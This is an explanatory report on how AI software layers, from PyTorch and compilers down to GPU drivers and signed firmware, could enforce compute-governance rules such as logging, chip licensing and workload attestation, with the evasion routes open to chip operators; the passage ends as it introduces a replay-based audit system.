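# Software frameworks, compilers and drivers as enforcement points for AI safety rules

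## Which software sits between an AI model and the chip, and who controls it?

AI models run on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs). Before a GPU can run a model's code, several layers of other software, together called the software stack, must translate the code, schedule it and deliver it to the hardware. A framework, such as PyTorch, is the library researchers use to write and train a model. A compiler turns the model's code into instructions for a particular chip. Libraries from the chip's vendor supply ready-made routines for common calculations. A driver on the host computer connects programs to the chip, and firmware runs on the device itself.

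Nearly every large AI system depends on this software, and a handful of organisations maintain most of it, so some researchers have proposed using it to enforce safety rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses chips that keep records of their work for a regulator, and chips that stop working when a licence expires. Changes to software and firmware could arrive much sooner than new chips, which is part of their appeal, though they rely on whatever protection existing devices already have. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that safety features built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmodified ones in frontier AI development: one to four years to change the leading designs, then about three more before the older generation is no longer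 useful.

This software runs on a machine that somebody else administers. The operator may be a cloud company, an AI developer or a university, and it decides what the machine runs. A rule's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the operator can rewrite the software layer that contains it.

### One training step, from PyTorch to the chip

Training repeats a short cycle many times. The program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, works backwards to find how much each of the model's internal numbers (its weights) contributed to it, and adjusts the weights slightly. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. *From Python to Silicon* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the example of one line of PyTorch that multiplies two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The result has about a million entries, each the sum of 1,024 products, so that line requires just over a billion multiplications.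 In training, the backward pass normally adds two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one for each of the original matrices.

PyTorch does little of this work itself. In its ordinary mode it passes each operation to a library from the chip's vendor: cuBLAS on an Nvidia GPU, rocBLAS on an AMD one. These libraries hold compute kernels, small programs that run on the GPU and that the vendor's engineers have tuned for speed. (The word has a second, unrelated meaning, the core of an operating system, and the "kernel driver" takes its name from that one.)

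PyTorch code can also reach the chip through a compiler. When a programmer adds the function torch.compile, PyTorch captures the model's operations as a graph, a map of which calculation feeds which. The default compiler, TorchInductor, then generates new code from the graph. Its main building block for GPUs is Triton, a language and compiler from OpenAI, according to PyTorch's documentation. An older version of the documentation adds that PyTorch captures the backward pass too, so the compiler can handle both halves of a training step. The compiler can merge several small operations into one and drop calculations whose results go unused. The GPU vendor's own compiler then turns the generated code into the chip's instructions, according to the cloud company General Compute. In Google's framework, JAX, a compiler called XLA does the same job as TorchInductor.

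Either way, the compute kernel must then reach the GPU. The program calls a programming interface, CUDA for Nvidia or HIP for AMD, whose functions reserve memory on the GPU, copy data there and launch calculations. "CUDA" can mean this interface alone or Nvidia's whole collection of libraries, compilers and runtime; AMD's collection is called ROCm. A runtime below the interface queues the jobs and dispatches them. The kernel driver then carries commands and data over the physical connection between the host computer and the GPU. It runs with the highest privileges on the host because it also manages the GPU's memory, power and temperature.

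O'Connor calls the kernel driver the only layer with direct access to the GPU, which is roughly right. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of Nvidia's H100, traces the traffic in more detail. The GPU's management processor communicates only with the kernel driver, but the engines that copy data also accept work from the part of CUDA that runs outside the operating system's kernel, so the kernel driver need not handle every command itself.

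The last layer is firmware, which runs on a management processor called the GPU System Processor (GSP). The GSP starts the GPU up and allocates its resources. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of Nvidia's driver manual, the driver used to perform these tasks on the host, and all GPUs since the Turing generation of 2018 use the firmware by default. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small processors like the GSP. They regard such processors as especially promising places for safety rules, because they have direct access to the chip's state and an attacker would find it hard to tamper with them. The GPU's main computing units, rather than these small processors, perform the billion multiplications, and the program then moves on to its next line.

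### Who maintains each layer

The upper layers of the stack are open-source projects, while the chip's vendor writes nearly all the software in the lower layers. Anyone may read, change and redistribute the open-source code. Meta created PyTorch and in 2022 transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google leads JAX and, with industry partners, XLA.

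| Layer | Main products | Maintainer | Source code | Can the operator replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch; JAX | PyTorch Foundation; Google | Open | Yes, with an edited copy or another framework |
| Framework's compiler | TorchInductor and Triton; XLA | PyTorch project and OpenAI; Google and partners | Open | Yes |
| Vendor's compiler | Nvidia's CUDA compiler; AMD's ROCm compiler | Nvidia; AMD | Nvidia's closed, AMD's open | Nvidia's: can keep an old version, cannot readily edit it. AMD's: yes |
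| Vendor libraries and runtime | CUDA (cuBLAS, cuDNN); ROCm (rocBLAS, MIOpen) | Nvidia; AMD | Nvidia's mostly closed, AMD's mostly open | Nvidia's: can keep an old version or write substitutes for parts. AMD's: yes |
| Kernel driver | Nvidia's open kernel modules; AMD's Linux driver | Nvidia; AMD | Open | Yes, with a version built from edited source |
| GPU firmware | Nvidia's GSP firmware and its counterparts | The chip's vendor | Closed | On recent Nvidia GPUs, only with firmware that Nvidia has signed |

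Nvidia long kept its kernel driver closed, but now publishes the source under either a permissive or a copyleft licence, at the user's choice. According to Nvidia's Linux driver manual, GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later work only with this open version. Operators can build it from source and run a modified version, but Nvidia still decides what goes into the official one. Its developers publish a snapshot of the code with each release, review patches from outsiders and merge those they approve. The published code covers only part of the full driver. The components outside the operating system's core are the same whichever version of the kernel driver an operator installs, and Gu and colleagues list the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver among the closed parts.

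Closed code is harder to change than open code, but an operator can still avoid a rule built into it by declining an update or by using compute kernels from outside the closed library, as is routine with Triton. Firmware is different because the chip itself checks where it came from.

### How signatures divide the stack

The check relies on code signing. A manufacturer computes a short digest of a program and signs the digest with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can test the signature, and the test fails if even one character of the program has changed. According to the US standards agency NIST (2018), a valid signature shows who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has modified it since. It does not show that the code is safe or that it does what its publisher claims.

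Secure boot makes a device check the signature on each piece of code as it starts up, and run only code that an approved party has signed. A root of trust checks the first piece, and each piece then checks the next. The root of trust is a key and a small amount of logic in the hardware that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia's recent GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and how the hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset.

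Gu and colleagues traced how the H100 loads the GSP's firmware, and their account shows that an operator can deliver the firmware but cannot run an altered copy. The firmware arrives in the same package as the driver. On start-up the driver, which the operator may have compiled from source, unpacks the firmware into the host's ordinary memory. It then sends the firmware's location, along with digests, public keys and signatures, to a separate security processor on the GPU, which has already passed its own boot check. The security processor copies the first part of the firmware, verifies the signature and lets it run. This first part then loads and verifies the much larger remainder. An operator could edit the file in the host's memory, but the edited copy would fail the check. The firmware is still Nvidia's even when the driver is not. Nouveau, an independently written Linux driver, can load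 the same firmware, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*.

Host computers also have secure boot. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the motherboard stores certificates, often preloaded from companies such as Microsoft and Red Hat, and checks the operating system's first programs against them. The operating system then checks its drivers. This usually doesn't extend the manufacturer's control to the driver, because on most servers the owner can add certificates or switch the check off. Secure boot on the host generally protects the operator from intruders. The GPU uses the same mechanism, but because someone other than the operator holds the key, it also restricts the operator.

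Old firmware keeps its valid signature after a newer version is released. If a manufacturer added a usage limit in version 5, an operator could avoid it by going back to version 4. Rollback protection prevents this. The device keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, loads only firmware with a higher number. Protection varies by product. For one server platform, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that after a move to firmware 1.8.0 or later in security mode, returning to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported", which could mean that the device blocks it or only that Nvidia does not offer help with it. Nvidia's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* has a section on forcing a firmware downgrade, so some machines may still accept old firmware.

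The signing key lets the manufacturer veto firmware but does not by itself let it install any. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* describes the usual division, in which the manufacturer authenticates an update and the owner authorises its installation. A signature also does not force a machine to use the firmware. Nvidia's manual for one 2025 driver release documents a setting that turns off the GSP firmware and leaves its tasks to the driver on the host. Secure boot is also not fully resistant to physical attack, as Petrie and Aarne note, and an operator has physical access to the machine.

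Another problem for regulators is that outsiders can hardly inspect this layer. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia had published few specifications for the processors involved. Nvidia attributed attestation to one processor in a talk and to another in its patents, and the researchers could not determine from outside which was correct. They thought the difference did not affect security, since both processors sit inside the trusted boundary. But it does matter to anyone who would have to confirm that a rule in the firmware works as its maker promises and does nothing else. Other companies hold keys too. Network cards and server-management controllers have their own firmware, often from other manufacturers, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a rule in one of these components might not need the GPU designer's help.

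### Three kinds of rule

A logging rule requires a record of specified facts about the work a machine does. Sastry and colleagues give the example of chips that record their workloads in a way that protects the developer's privacy but lets a regulator check later whether the developer followed the rules. A logging rule does not block any work, so its value depends on the accuracy of the record, and therefore on whether the operator can edit the record or the program that writes it.

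A usage limit caps how much computation a machine will perform, or what kind. Sastry and colleagues examined a proposal to limit the connections between chips. Training the most capable models takes thousands of chips in constant communication. Chips in an approved group could exchange data at full speed, but their links to any chip outside the group would be drastically slower. A developer could then own many chips but not combine them efficiently into one large training cluster. The right speed for the outside links was an open question, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a limit might also hamper harmless work.

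Workload attestation is evidence of which computation a machine has run. It builds on ordinary attestation, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines as a process in which the hardware issues a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, traceable to the manufacturer's root of trust. Ordinary attestation can establish that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not whether it spent the past month training a model or forecasting the weather. Petrie and Aarne describe an attempt by the company EQTY Lab to go further. Keys inside the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software present at the start, and a temporary key then signs whatever data and code the developer loads for training. An auditor with the complete logs can check them against the signatures. In this simple form the auditor also sees the developer's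 data and code, so Petrie and Aarne want automated checks that would reveal only whether the work complied.

### Reminding, detecting and stopping

A warning in PyTorch, or a log that is on by default, may be enough for operators who intend to comply but might forget a duty or not know it exists. They could delete either one, but this hardly matters if they intend to comply. An open framework also lets them read exactly what it records. The same measures can be useless against operators who don't intend to comply.

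An operator who cheats in secret is harder to deal with, because the verifier, the outside party that wants evidence, needs records that the operator cannot forge. Petrie and Aarne think software could help if it is backed by a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can prove what code it runs. This makes false records harder to produce, but they note that a developer can still run other software without these checks. Genuine records from some chips also give the verifier no information about chips it doesn't know exist. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the protection would withstand a sophisticated operator with unrestricted physical access. They think it might suffice for domestic regulation, since a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it from its own country's authorities.

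A determined operator may not care about being detected. A government that has decided to leave an agreement, for instance, gains nothing from concealment once it has what it wants, and only a mechanism that halts the computation would stop it. Petrie and Aarne's requirements for physical protection also distinguish detection from prevention. Verifying past use requires only that tampering with many devices leaves traces, while guaranteeing future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the rule.

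If the aim is to provide evidence of compliance, operators can install rule updates when they choose, because the attestation will show which version they run. But an operator could avoid a new rule by never installing it, which is a problem if the aim is to compel compliance. Petrie and Aarne propose that the chip should need a new licence at regular intervals to keep working, with each licence specifying the oldest acceptable version of the rules. With a three-month licence, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce that delay but add to the burden on everyone who complies.

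Sastry and colleagues raised a more basic objection to this kind of remote control. An attacker who captured the mechanism could use it to disable computing infrastructure, and its legitimate holder could abuse it. The researchers thought it might be warranted only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high, and in 2024 they called this sort of technical enforcement highly speculative.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest combining detection with enforcement by giving a chip its next licence only after auditors have seen evidence that its recent work met the rules. The scheme might run on chips already in use, with ordinary software producing the evidence and firmware checking the licence. An operator who removed the software would have no evidence to show and would lose the licence. The manufacturer would still have to sign the firmware containing the check, and existing machines would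 get it only when their operators installed the update.

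## What rules have been proposed for these layers, and what could each layer see or stop?

Researchers, engineers and forum writers have proposed rules for nearly every layer of the software stack. Most rules for the upper layers would require checks on the model or its training data, while most rules for the lower layers would ration the chip's running time, with a regulator deciding who gets how much.

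### Rules inside the framework and compiler

One proposal for PyTorch comes from data protection rather than AI safety. In *From Gradients to Governance*, a talk for PyTorch developers, Romashko and Walsh, two engineers at the software company Red Hat, point out that PyTorch tracks a model's parameters, its errors and its graph of calculations, but not where the training data came from or what people consented to. They suggest labelling each tensor, the block of numbers that PyTorch passes from one operation to the next, with its origin, its legal jurisdiction, the terms of consent and the tensor it derives from. An engine inside PyTorch would check the labels against a store of rules whenever a program loaded data, trained a model or saved one. If a program mixed European and American data, the engine could log this or block it before training began. In a more modest version, PyTorch would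 only send out records in a standard format, which an auditor could search afterwards. Romashko and Walsh list several open problems, including the loss of speed, training spread over many machines, and attestation.

Petrie and Aarne consider a stricter arrangement, in which developers can reach the hardware only through a framework with a limited set of functions. To start training, a developer would have to enter the model's size and number of layers, which would make a limit on either trivial to check. The framework could also omit the functions that forbidden work requires. Petrie and Aarne think it might be easier to adapt PyTorch than to write a new framework, but they warn that PyTorch's code may contain weaknesses, since its programmers did not originally write it to be secure. The scheme also needs something below the framework to block every other route to the chip, because otherwise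 an operator can install a different framework.

The compiler is another place to check computations, because it works from a graph of the model's operations. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early outline of a secure processor that would sit beside AI chips, suggests analysing such graphs for the maximum number of operations they can require. The sizes of the matrices determine this count, so a checker could reject an oversized computation before it started. This works less well for models that choose their calculations as they run. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each piece of input passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, and nobody can list those choices in advance. Petrie and Aarne propose that developers of such models declare each operation as it happens. They roughly estimate that the declarations from 100,000 chips working on one job would total a gigabyte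 per second, too much for each chip to keep a full copy. Petrie and Aarne also want a separate trusted processor to repeat random portions of the work, to confirm that the chips ran what the developer declared.

### Permission checks in the driver

A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that Nvidia's CUDA driver refuse to load any model without a safety certificate. The proposal is aimed at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An AI company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, but not how they use a downloaded copy. Every copy still needs a chip to run, so the proposal would put the check there. The scheme is based on the certificates that websites obtain from recognised authorities so that browsers will trust their encrypted connections.

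An operator could keep an old version of CUDA that lacks the check. The author replies that new GPUs tend to work only with recent versions, and that very large models run less efficiently on old GPUs. This is plausible, but the rule would then take effect only as operators replaced their hardware. The author also thinks the change could be as simple as adding a feature to the next CUDA release, which seems optimistic. Programs ask the driver to reserve memory, copy numbers into it and start calculations. Nothing in those requests identifies the numbers as a particular model, so other software would have to identify the model and present the certificate. The author built a proof of concept on AMD's protected-processing technology instead, because CUDA's source code is closed.

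*Share AI safety ideas both crazy and not*, an earlier forum discussion, includes the related idea of giving firmware and software an updatable list of dangerous models to block or approved models to allow. A list of dangerous models would stop only those that someone had already identified. Allowing only approved models would also stop dangerous models that no one had identified, but it would delay every harmless new model until someone had examined it.

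*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, by the pseudonymous writer porby (2023), proposes that GPUs run only with signed drivers, and that those sold for AI data centres stop working unless they receive a periodic permission signal from a regulator. This scheme would not need to recognise models. The regulator would withhold the signal if the owner could not document how it had acquired the chips or refused an audit. Auditors would ask about the size of a training run, the data, the model's expected abilities and its intended customers, and would visit the machines to check the answers. An owner of 16 H100s might not be audited, since it poses far less risk than an owner of 140,000.

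In 2023 porby thought that Nvidia might already require signed drivers, but Nvidia's GPUs check the signature on their firmware, not on the kernel driver, which operators can compile themselves. The plan's permission check would therefore have to move into the firmware, or Nvidia would have to add a new check on the driver. The plan is aimed at large companies in countries where such companies mostly obey the law, and porby expected an extremely capable hostile actor to defeat it.

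### Petrie's firmware licence

The most detailed public design for existing chips puts the permission check in firmware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, looked for the simplest version of "offline licensing", an idea from two reports published that January. A licence is a small file that lists the chip it applies to, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). The regulator signs the file with a private key. The matching public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects the key from alteration.

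After secure boot, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It searches its memory for a licence. The licence must name this particular chip, have a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, grant a sensible allowance and carry the regulator's valid signature.
2. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and performs no computations until a valid licence arrives.
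3. If a licence passes, the chip records its number, so that nobody can use it again, and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about 6.8 days at an assumed speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second. A chip in constant use would need about 54 such licences a year, and an owner of 100,000 chips would need more than five million. Petrie expects owners to automate most of the licensing. In the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence.

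The device needs firmware verification and rollback protection, which stop an owner from running altered or older firmware that lacks the licence check. It also needs secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off and resists changes from outside, to store the chip's identity and the record of used licences. Petrie inferred from a product brief for Nvidia's H100 that the chip has all three. He could not tell how much of the secure memory was free, and thought chips might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit and lasted 6.8 days, 100 bits would last less than two years. Larger licences would solve that problem, but a regulator would also wait longer for a chip to stop.

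Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. In the best case, manufacturers could deploy the system within a year, on both new chips and those already sold. He called these figures rough because the details of the chips are not public, but he thought the system would probably be simpler to build than Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, since the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

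Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still classed on-chip metering as needing research and development. That rating covers meters that count arithmetic operations, which is harder than counting clock cycles. Ansari considers the performance counters on existing chips the cheapest basis for a meter but the weakest against a hostile operator, because chipmakers designed them for debugging.

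Owners would have to cooperate in updating the firmware on chips already in use. Petrie suggests that governments could compel the update, or favour owners who had installed it when they next apply to buy chips. Manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. The owner would then have to show, through attestation, that the chip had also raised its minimum firmware version, because a single flawed release could otherwise undermine the system indefinitely on every chip that still accepted it. The scheme also depends on two secret keys, the regulator's for licences and the manufacturer's for firmware, and anyone who obtained either one could get around it. Petrie suggests protecting the regulator's key by requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group.

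Firmware licensing remains vulnerable to physical attacks on the chip. Petrie argued that these attacks might require expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on the thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs.

### Firmware first, stronger hardware later

One of the January 2024 reports behind Petrie's design is *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposes starting with firmware updates for exported chips. The updates would tie an early form of operating licence to the terms of the export licence, as an extra precaution for sales already planned to places with a high risk of smuggling. The next stage would make chips tamper-evident, so that an inspector could tell whether somebody had interfered with them. Later generations would move towards tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for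 inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to achieve adequate hardware security.

The stages correspond roughly to three kinds of opponent that CNAS distinguishes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) repeats the definitions. Firmware alone might be enough in a minimally adversarial setting, where attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. Tamper evidence would help against operators who cheat in secret, as long as somebody inspects the chips. Operators who don't mind being caught would call for tamper-proofing.

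Other proposals would add more rules to the same base. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes firmware that works out which country a chip is in by timing signals from known locations, connects only to approved chips, and needs explicit permission to switch between training models and running them. The paper presents this as a supplement to export controls that would reduce the number of working smuggled chips, and it is not meant to be perfectly secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would use licences and caps on total operations as a worldwide "pause button" for the largest training runs. This is much harder, because the controls would have to withstand governments as well as smugglers. The paper acknowledges that some of its mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are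 not ready.

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as an existing example of commercial licensing of chip functions. Customers buy licences to unlock certain features of a processor. This shows that the mechanism can work technically, but Intel's customers want the features they pay for, so it is little evidence of how well the mechanism would work against owners who want to escape it.

### The trade-off between knowledge and control

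The layers with the most information about a model are the easiest for an operator to replace. Firmware is much harder to replace, but it has little information about what a model is for.

| Layer | What a rule there could observe | What it could stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The model's structure and size; labels on the training data | A model over a size limit; a forbidden mixture of data | The operator can replace the framework |
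| Compiler | The graph of operations and, for many models, their number | A computation over a declared limit | The operator can replace the compiler; some models have no fixed graph |
| Driver and CUDA | Memory reserved, data copied, calculations started | Any job without a certificate or permission | The data carry no reliable sign of which model they belong to; the operator can keep an old version or rebuild the open parts |
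| Firmware | The chip's identity, clock cycles, activity counters | All work on the chip, or work beyond an allowance | Little information about the purpose of the work or about other chips in the same job |

At the lowest layers, it is harder to tell what a computation is for than to get access to it. Petrie and Aarne cite a description of the GPU System Processor, the GPU's management processor, as having full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. But a matrix multiplication uses the same arithmetic in a chatbot as in a weather forecast. PyTorch code contains names and structure that distinguish the two, but most of that information is gone by the time the work reaches the chip.

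O'Gara and colleagues list what various meters could indicate about a chip's work. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that many of them are training or running one model together, and heavy use of the arithmetic units suggests matrix multiplication. Clock cycles and energy show only how busy the chip is. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a 2026 forum post, describes an experiment by Rahman and Tajdari, who took readings such as temperature, power and memory use once a second through Nvidia's management library. Their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy, with no access to the model or its data, when the operator acted in good faith. That result may not hold for an operator acting in bad faith, because the readings pass through software the operator controls. Even a perfect classifier of this kind could detect training but not identify what was being trained.

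A regulator also learns little about a large job from a single chip's meter. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If a chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a round figure for an H100 at full speed, one of Petrie's example licences covers about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. A training run at the EU threshold would use about 17,000 licences. A regulator could not tell from the licences alone whether 17,000 chips had spent a week training one model or running unrelated jobs.

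The framework's advantage also has limits. CNAS mentions a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained on biological sequence data with more than a certain amount of computation. The labels Romashko and Walsh want could help a company comply with such a rule if whoever loaded the data labelled it truthfully, but they would not show whether the company meant to design vaccines or pathogens. To judge intent, a regulator would need something like porby's audits, whichever layer enforced the rule. This is one reason to combine layers, as Petrie and Aarne do by making a firmware licence depend on evidence from higher-level software.

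### How much time software would save

The main argument for using software and firmware, despite these weaknesses, is speed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in mechanism would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer begins serious work. Had one begun in April 2025, when they wrote, this would have happened between the end of 2028 and early 2033. The estimate is based partly on a rough guess at the time needed to change the leading designs, and partly on an analysis of Nvidia's installed chips by the research group Epoch AI, which suggests that an older generation stays useful for frontier work for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one appears. The wait would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because old chips would then make up a larger share of the total for longer.

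Ansari adds four years of deployment to CNAS's 18 months to four years of development and gets a similar range, five and a half to eight years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues for hardware controls rather than restrictions on published models, also expects chips without any attestation to stay in use for a substantial period. Petrie's figure of one year for firmware is much shorter. His licences would have the same format on later, more secure chips, so a regulator could set up its approval process early and keep it when the hardware improved.

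The saving is smaller if firmware has to be secure before anyone can rely on it. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, separates mechanisms that could use functions already present on advanced chips, such as checking location by signal delay, from others that may need years of research to implement securely. It proposes phasing in the legal duty. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) deliberately takes the slower route. It proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip, each able to prevent the chip's use, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Firmware looks most useful as a stopgap, and for owners who would lose more by being caught than they would gain by cheating.

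### Isolated networks, off-switches and the missing safety test

Many computing centres keep sensitive machines off the internet. A commenter on porby's post objected that a chip that had to contact a regulator would stop working there, harming national security. The reply was that the chip needs only a small signed token, which staff can bring in by hand. Petrie's design works the same way. An owner could email the regulator a list of chip identities and receive the licences in return. For sites that need frequent renewals, Petrie and Aarne also mention data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction.

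That answers the worry about getting licences in, but some information must also come out. A regulator that wants proof that firmware has been updated needs a report from the chip. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie's fallback is to have the chip generate a new request each time it starts. The security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would need to send out about 10 kilobytes, which the paper acknowledges may alarm the owners of isolated data centres. Inspections could replace some of these reports, but they would require staff and access.

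The same commenter shared Sastry and colleagues' concern that such a mechanism could serve as a kill switch over computing infrastructure. Supporters of licensing largely accept the description. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says that a licence required even for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch". It contrasts this with a common set of rules for all devices, which gives the rule-maker less power over any one owner. porby offered a political answer, in which American regulators would control the signal for American owners, other countries could have their own agencies, and systems that could not tolerate the feature might follow a separate legal path.

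Technical measures could limit the danger, but each has a drawback. Requiring several parties to sign makes abuse by one of them harder, but it also lets a minority block an urgent decision. O'Gara and colleagues note that an expired licence could slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Petrie and Aarne discuss a guaranteed minimum level of performance that no later update could take away. A minimum set too high would leave little to govern, and nobody could repair a security flaw in the guaranteed version without the users' cooperation. A hospital with a three-month reserve of unused licences could keep operating during a cyberattack on the regulator, but a developer with the same reserve could spend three months ignoring an order to stop. Petrie therefore treats stockpiling as a weakness and suggests that regulators demand proof that old licences have been used before they issue more.

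A more basic difficulty with the certificate proposal, which its author admits, is that nobody has an agreed test for whether a model is safe. Website certificates don't need such a test, because a certificate authority confirms only that an applicant controls a web address, which is easy to check, and does not vouch for the site's honesty. The author suggests checking instead that a model is identical to the version its developer released, assuming that developers build in at least reasonable safeguards. This would exclude copies retrained for harmful purposes, but it would also exclude the harmless retrained versions that researchers and hobbyists make all the time, and it would approve an original that was dangerous from the start. The author would therefore apply the rule only to very capable models, for example those at or above the third of the safety levels that the AI company Anthropic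 has used to classify its models. That spares most hobbyists, but somebody must then measure each model's capability before the driver can apply the rule.

Petrie's licence needs no such test, because the regulator approves an owner without examining any model. The regulator must still decide which owners deserve approval. Petrie left open the criteria and the choice of regulator, though he advised against letting chip manufacturers decide, because they might hesitate to refuse a licence for fear of bad publicity.

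## Can software prove to an outsider what a computer has run?

If a law required PyTorch to record the size of every training run, an operator could edit the program or its log and give the verifier a false record that looked exactly like an honest one. Existing regulation has the same weakness. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers to report their own computing totals, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

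Better evidence has to come from something the operator doesn't control, such as a key locked inside the chip, a second computer that repeats the work, or a sensor on the power cable.

### What attestation proves

Attestation uses the key inside the chip. Nvidia describes the steps in its announcement of a monitoring service for data centres:

1. A program on the host computer asks the GPU for measurements of its state. A measurement is typically a digest of the loaded code.
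2. The GPU signs the measurements with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust, so the operator can pass the report on but not alter it.
3. The host program sends the report to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. The service compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The host program can run entirely under the operator's control, because it only carries messages. It could still deliver an old report in place of a new one. To guard against this, the verifier usually puts a fresh random number in each request, and the device must include that number in what it signs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study of how rival states could check each other's AI projects, includes this precaution in its design.

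A pass shows only that a genuine Nvidia GPU was running firmware Nvidia recognises when it responded. It does not show which model the GPU trained or what other machines were doing, and it does not cover the time between requests. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to cover that time, including a hardware counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, and requests at random times that the chip must respond to quickly. They note that quick responses may be impossible on an isolated network.

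Nvidia supplies the reference values and decides whether a GPU matches them. This suits a data centre that wants to find misconfigured GPUs, and an American regulator would probably accept it. A Chinese verifier would have less reason to accept it. Baker and colleagues list untrusted designers and manufacturers among the inherent difficulties of relying on chip security features.

### Certificates for the work itself

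Workload attestation needs trustworthy software that observes the job as it runs. A trusted execution environment can provide this on a small scale. The processor signs a program's output, so a verifier can tell which program produced it, and the operator cannot read the data inside. Two parties who distrust each other can also share one. For example, a developer supplies a secret model and an evaluator supplies secret test questions. Both inspect the program that will combine them, and only the score comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried such confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

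A large training run is much harder to protect this way. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's version was in early access and worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

Baker and colleagues want to extend the idea to whole clusters with what they call hardware-backed workload certificates. A certificate might confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that a particular text came from a particular model. When loading a job, the operator must declare whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which areas of memory will hold the weights and the data. System software, which secure boot keeps in place, compares the declaration with what the job then does. During training, for instance, the chips repeatedly pool their results to update the weights,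 so their traffic should match the memory the operator labelled as weights. The software can assess the job immediately or sign a record for the verifier to examine later.

The verifier also needs the complete set of certificates, because an operator could withhold the inconvenient ones. Chips could keep a secure count of the certificates they issue. The verifier could also add up the chip-hours that the certificates cover. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the certificates cover 6.48 million, the operator would have to explain the remaining 720,000, which would be enough to run 1,000 chips all month.

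Baker and colleagues cite an open-source project from 2023 that produces limited certificates, but the full scheme remains a proposal. Its central step is to identify a model and its data when the operator may be disguising both, which they consider an unsolved research problem. Ansari also places proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. The hardware is another weakness, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections in leading companies' chips. Baker and colleagues think the protections in current AI chips are unlikely to be robust.

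### Re-running a sample of the work

A verifier who distrusts the operator's chips can repeat part of the work on other machines and compare the results with the log. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built such a system for cases where a customer pays another company to fine-tune (adapt) an existing model.

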